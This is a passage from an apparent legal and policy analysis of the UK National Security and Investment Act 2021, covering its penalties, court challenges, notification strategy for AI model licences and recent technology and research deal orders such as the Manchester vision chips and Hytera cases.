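A person who breaches an interim or final order without reasonable excuse can face up to five years in prison. The minister can instead impose a civil penalty on a business of up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the breach continues, the minister can add a daily penalty of up to £200,000 or 0.1% of turnover, whichever is higher. The same prison term and fixed penalty apply to completing a notifiable acquisition without approval. Directors and other officers can be personally liable if they agreed to the offence or it resulted from their neglect.

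Failing to answer an information notice carries up to two years in prison, or civil penalties of up to £30,000 plus £15,000 a day. Knowingly or recklessly giving the minister false information carries the same maximum prison term and a fixed penalty of up to £30,000.

### Challenges in court

A party must normally file a claim challenging a final order within 28 days. FTDI Holding filed on the last day. If some of the evidence is secret, security-cleared lawyers known as special advocates make submissions on it without the claimant present.

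The courts have shown ministers considerable deference. In FTDI's case, the court accepted that conditions on the company's management could have reduced the risk, but it gave great weight to the minister's view that only a sale would reduce it enough. It also held that the reasons in the order were "largely formulaic" and did not meet the Act's requirements, but the order remained valid because internal documents showed that the minister had sufficient reasons.

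LetterOne had to sell Upp after a final order in December 2022. It had invested £143.7 million, and it said that bidders offered less because they knew it had to sell. It sought compensation for the difference between the sale price and the market value, relying on the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights. The High Court dismissed the claim, and the Court of Appeal dismissed LetterOne's appeal in November 2025. The Court of Appeal explained that judges must decide for themselves whether an interference with property is proportionate, but must give special weight to the assessments of ministers with expertise in national security. CMS concludes in *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation* that investors bear the risk of significant losses in a forced sale.

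That conclusion may not last, because the UK Supreme Court gave LetterOne permission to appeal in March 2026 and listed the hearing for 10 November (*R (on the application of L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another)*, 2026). The court had not published a judgment by late November. The appeal concerns whether the state can force a sale without ensuring that the owner recovers market value, if paying that value would not undermine the purpose of the order. A win for LetterOne would make forced sales more expensive for the government, but it would not narrow ministers' grounds for ordering them.

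### Whether to notify

The acquirer or the seller can notify an asset deal voluntarily, before or after completion. The Act defines a seller as someone who has "ceded control", which awkwardly describes a developer that grants a non-exclusive licence and keeps using its model. It would be safer for the licensee to file the notice, or for both parties to file it jointly.

The main benefit of clearance for an AI developer is that it removes the risk of ministers returning to the same licence in three years because the model has turned out to be more capable than anyone expected. The notification has to describe the model accurately, though. A developer that states, without testing, that its model cannot assist with cyber attacks could give the government grounds to reopen the case. A statement that was accurate when made should not become false merely because someone later improves the model.

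The main burden is delay. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that the ISU has no statutory deadline for accepting a notification, and the 30 working days begin only after acceptance. A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* reports that acceptance took longer in the year to March 2026, and Goodwin advises businesses to allow for this. Parties to an asset deal may complete it while they wait, unless an interim order prevents them, but they risk having to undo it.

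Parties that do not notify may never hear from the government. The law firm Bristows reports that ministers called in only six unnotified deals in 2025–26. For an ordinary software licence, the chance of a call-in is too small to justify a filing. A developer about to give the weights of an advanced model to a company with links to a hostile state has more reason to notify. Notifying might delay the deal by a few months, but an unnotified deal could be open to challenge for five years. If ministers later ordered the developer to end the licence, it might have no reliable way to recover the weights.

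## How the powers have been used on technology and research deals

The UK government reports each year on how it has used the Act. In the year to 31 March 2026, the ISU received 1,324 notifications, up from 1,143 the year before and 46% more than in 2023–24, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Ministers issued 60 call-in notices and made nine final orders, one of which blocked a deal outright. The figures in the breakdown below come from Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026), except for the single call-in of a deal awaiting retrospective validation, which follows from the totals.

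| How the deal reached the ISU | Notifications received | Call-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory notification | 1,135 | 42 |
| Voluntary notification | 147 | 11 |
| Application for retrospective validation | 42 | 1 |
| No notification | n/a | 6 |

The Cabinet Office did not give separate totals for asset deals or AI deals when it announced these figures. Mandatory notification and retrospective validation apply only to acquisitions of entities, so probably no more than 17 of the call-ins in the table concerned assets. For comparison, the government counted 33 asset call-ins over 27 months in its 2024 review.

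There were also few final orders in AI cases. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) links five of the nine orders to advanced materials, three to data infrastructure and two to military and dual-use technology. These were the three most affected areas, so AI accounted for at most two orders, and possibly none.

Ministers cleared 44 called-in deals without conditions during the year, after a median of 24 working days. Final orders took a median of 69 working days. Neither figure includes pauses. According to Dechert, the ISU took a median of 13 working days to accept a voluntary notification, up from eight the year before.

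Parties withdrew from another four deals after a call-in, two of which involved academic research and development. The government does not have to publish anything about an abandoned deal, so other universities cannot learn what went wrong. Dechert also criticises the annual report for not explaining why ministers called in particular deals, why some sectors and countries attract more scrutiny, or what conditions ministers imposed. Outsiders rely mainly on the notices of final orders for information about individual cases.

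### The Manchester vision chips

The first deal that ministers prohibited under the Act was a licence of research from the University of Manchester, which had developed two vision chips, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7. Wilson Gunn's *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 and IP licensing* (2022) describes SCAMP as a programmable machine-vision device, inspired by biology, that combines a fast, low-power camera with a new design of processor circuit. SCAMP picks out some of the relevant information itself and passes it on, whereas an ordinary camera sends whole images to a computer for analysis.

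The university agreed to license the technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company, which could use it to develop, test, manufacture and sell products. Neither party had to notify the government, but the university seems to have done so voluntarily, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *First Prohibition Order under U.K. NSI Act 2021*.

The business secretary, who then held the powers, blocked the licence on 20 July 2022. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) gives brief reasons. The technology had dual-use applications, someone could use it to build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten the UK, and the risk would arise when the intellectual property passed to the company. The notice contains no allegation that the company had military customers or planned any military use, and no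 explanation of why conditions would not have been enough.

Six months later the minister changed the order. Under the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023), the university could share the technology in certain circumstances if the minister agreed. The variation also clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees, but it kept the prohibition. These changes suggest that the original order had not only stopped the licence but also restricted how the university itself handled the technology. Such restrictions could be awkward for a laboratory whose researchers publish papers, work with outside partners and change jobs.

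SCAMP is a vision chip technology related to AI, but it is not an AI model. A vision chip performs one of the three functions in the AI schedule's definition, perceiving, and part of another, interpreting. A robot that used one to track moving objects would probably meet the whole definition, and tracking objects is a listed purpose. But Manchester was licensing a chip technology, and the minister's published reasons did not mention AI, though they would apply equally to software that did the same job.

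### Later research and asset deals

Ministers have since made final orders on several other transfers of research and technology.

| Parties | Asset | Decision | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Liverpool and Pinggao Group | Joint energy research institute | Approved with conditions, June 2024 | Revoked, November 2025 |
| Versarien and Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology (BIMT) | Graphene know-how, intellectual property and physical assets | Blocked, August 2025 | Revoked, February 2026 |
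| University of Birmingham and Lace Lithography | Patent applications and know-how for making chips | Approved with conditions, August 2026 | |
| TTG Global Solutions, Simcomm and Hytera | Rights to mobile radio technology | Final order, November 2026 | |

The UK government's running list, *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), also includes a 2023 order on the imaging company Voyis, which was acquiring assets from the University of Southampton.

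In the Liverpool case, ministers were worried about research outside the deal. The university and Pinggao, a Chinese company, planned an institute to work on renewable energy, power switching and energy storage. According to the UK government's *Joint venture between the University of Liverpool and Pinggao Group Ltd*, the institute's location could make it easier to gain access to the university's other research and intellectual property.

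The minister therefore required the university to set up an "Insider Threat Stakeholder Group", chaired by someone with UK security clearance. The group would protect the university's wider research and oversee the institute staff's physical access, use of business systems, visitors, further research bids and certain purchases. The minister had to approve its terms of reference before the institute could open. All these duties applied to the university, not to Pinggao.

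Pinggao later told the ISU that the institute would not go ahead, and the minister revoked the order. In the revocation notice, the UK government called the institute itself a qualifying asset. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, since an institute is an organisation rather than property or information. The government could more naturally have identified the rights Pinggao was to receive over the institute's premises, equipment or research.

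The Versarien case concerned graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. Versarien, a British materials company, planned a joint venture with BIMT, a Chinese company founded in 2024, to develop products for cars and batteries (Fearns, Entwisle and Murdoch, 2025, *UK Blocks Transfer of Graphene Assets on National Security Grounds*). The minister blocked it to protect know-how and intellectual property with dual-use applications. The order, described in the UK government's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc*, barred BIMT and the venture from acquiring or using Versarien's assets. These included assets available to Versarien through its access to the British graphene industry and universities, so Versarien could not give BIMT the benefit of research that it could use but did not own.

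The order must be the one outright prohibition in the 2025–26 figures, so the only deal ministers blocked that year was an asset deal, which nobody was required to notify.

After the parties abandoned the venture, the UK government revoked the order in February 2026 because they were no longer contemplating a trigger event. As in the Liverpool case, the minister did not conclude that the transfer had become safe. If the parties revived either plan, ministers could presumably call it in again.

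The buyer in the Birmingham case, Lace Lithography, came from a friendly country. It is a Norwegian start-up that wants to pattern chips with beams of helium atoms instead of light. According to *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho* (van Gerven, 2026), atoms avoid a physical limit on how small a feature light can print, and Lace expects to commercialise the technology in the next decade. Microsoft's venture fund is among its investors.

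The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how* (2026) records the order on the Norwegian company Lace's purchase of chip IP from Birmingham University. Ministers approved the purchase subject to conditions, according to Menon's *Norway’s Lace gains conditional UK approval to buy Birmingham University chip IP* (2026). They were evidently willing to intervene years before the technology reaches the market, even though Norway is a NATO ally.

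### TTG and Hytera

Ministers made two orders in 2026 about the British telecommunications business TTG, one on its shares and one on its technology. In June, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster made an order on Shenzhen HYT's purchase of the whole company (Cabinet Office, *Acquisition of TTG Global Solutions Group Limited by Shenzhen HYT*, 2026). The order blocked the purchase, according to Menon's *UK blocks China’s Shenzhen HYT from buying TTG Global* (2026). The government said it was concerned about TTG's role as a supplier to critical national infrastructure and its access to sensitive data. Morgan Lewis' *Hytera's Acquisition of UK Communications Provider Blocked Under NSIA* (2026) describes the would-be buyer as Hytera, a Chinese maker of radio equipment.

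On 23 November, the government announced another order. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition by Simcomm Science & Technology Co., Limited and Hytera Communications (UK)* (2026) concerns rights related to TTG's intellectual property and know-how for digital mobile radio. A final order can allow a deal on conditions, so this one does not necessarily mean that ministers blocked the transfer.

The two orders cover separate trigger events. Barring a group from buying a company's shares does not necessarily stop it from taking a licence to the company's technology, and ministers may have to examine the licence separately. The timing suggests that Hytera turned to the technology after failing to buy the company, but the two businesses could also have had an earlier arrangement.

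Owning TTG may also have carried different risks from licensing its radio designs. An owner could have influenced TTG's infrastructure contracts and perhaps seen sensitive data. A licensee would not necessarily be able to do either, so ministers may have had a further concern about the technology itself.

The 2026 announcements suggest that the decision-maker changed mid-year. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster made the June order, but a junior minister acting for "the Secretary of State" made the Birmingham order in August, and the Secretary of State made the November order. This is consistent with Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's report that the ISU moved to the business department in July.

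### AI in the published record

No AI model, dataset or AI software licence appears in the titles in the UK government's list, which ran to April 2026, or in the titles of the later orders on TTG, Birmingham, FTDI and Truflo. Some of the listed companies may still use or develop AI, and an order on a company's shares covers everything the company does. Ministers may also have called in AI licences and cleared them without any public record.

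Any lesson for AI must therefore be inferred from other technologies. The Manchester case is the nearest precedent, and it suggests ministers could block a licence of model weights because of what the weights might be used for, even if the licensee has an ordinary commercial plan. The Liverpool case suggests they might worry about a partner's access to a laboratory's other work. In an AI laboratory, a partner could get that access through a shared computing cluster or code repository as well as a shared building.

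Orders on share purchases give some idea of the conditions ministers might attach to an AI licence. Dechert's wider review of 2026 describes an order on ESCO Maritime Solutions' purchase of Ultra PMES that required information security measures and a security sub-committee to oversee compliance. The parties to a deal between Balmoral Comtec and Freudenberg had to meet specific cyber security standards. Ministers could require an AI licensee to store model weights to a set standard and limit which staff can access them. Such conditions would be hard to enforce against a licensee with no British business.

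Ministers may be readier to block a transfer of technology than a purchase of shares, because know-how is hard to take back once someone has learned it. Leonidas Theodosiou, a partner at Morgan Lewis, says that outright prohibitions remain uncommon. Yet ministers blocked two of the four asset deals involving Manchester, Liverpool, Versarien and Birmingham, though four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

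### Secrecy and predictability

Goodwin calls the process a "black box", which is fair for deals that end without a final order. Even a published order may be a poor guide to the minister's thinking, as the FTDI case showed.

The government has good reasons to withhold some information. Explaining exactly why a chip or dataset was sensitive could show an adversary what to look for, and a start-up might lose customers or investors if the government announced every call-in before ministers had found any risk. These reasons are much weaker for general statistics. The government could publish how many licences it had called in over several years, and the conditions it usually imposed, without identifying anyone.

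The government called in 4.4% of the notifications it reviewed in 2025–26, compared with 4.5% the year before, and final orders fell from 17 to nine. These figures are reasonable evidence that ministers have not become more interventionist overall. They are less useful to a university deciding whether to sign a particular licence, because most of the notifications were mandatory filings about shares. According to Dechert, ministers called in 10% of voluntary notifications, which suggests that parties tend to file voluntarily when they already see a risk.

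The acquirer's nationality is a better guide. Acquirers associated with China appeared in only 2% of notifications but 30% of call-ins, so a Chinese buyer should expect a high chance of a full review. But a review often ends in clearance. Travers Smith's percentages imply that ministers cleared about 14 deals with Chinese-associated acquirers without conditions that year and imposed final orders on three. It is therefore easier to predict whether ministers will examine such a deal than what they will decide. Dan Spacie's September commentary for RUSI, which called screening "hard to predict" in its title, could be right about individual outcomes even though the overall rates are steady.

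### The Commons committee's proposals

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the business department, criticised the government's decisions on China more broadly for "reactivity, inconsistency, and opacity" in *China and the UK economy* (2026), published on 2 November. Its examples were the emergency takeover of British Steel from its Chinese owners and the government's treatment of Ming Yang, a Chinese wind turbine maker. The committee's *Government has failed to deliver on China promises, says BIST Committee* (2026) says ministers blocked Ming Yang's planned £1.5 billion factory at the last minute, after years of negotiations. Neither case was about licensing technology, so they are only indirect evidence of how ministers handle asset deals under the Act.

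The committee wants ministers to do more to prevent sensitive technology and data from reaching China. It recommended more resources for research security and stronger powers of "continuous review" over foreign ownership of British assets in strategic sectors. It also proposed closing a "red zone" to Chinese trade and investment. This zone would cover a small number of capabilities that Britain should keep for itself or develop with allies. Other areas would be open, with safeguards where necessary.

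A published red zone would make some decisions easier to predict. A university would know before negotiating that it could not sell certain technology to a Chinese company. The zone would be hard to define for AI, since the same model can write marketing copy and find flaws in software. Ministers would still have to judge many cases individually.

Continuous review could make licences less secure. Ministers cannot normally review the same deal repeatedly. Being able to do so would help them respond when a technology became more dangerous, but it would also weaken the main benefit of clearance. The committee's summary refers to foreign ownership, so it is unclear whether the new power would cover a non-exclusive licence, where the British developer remains the owner.

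Paul, Weiss' *UK Parliament calls for a new approach to economic security* reports that in November 2025 the committee's predecessor also proposed changing the Act in the other direction, to encourage investment from friendly countries. The two proposals are compatible if ministers treat allied and Chinese buyers differently, but that would be in tension with their policy of not judging acquirers solely by country of origin. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee's report, so its response to the November 2026 proposals is due in early January 2027.
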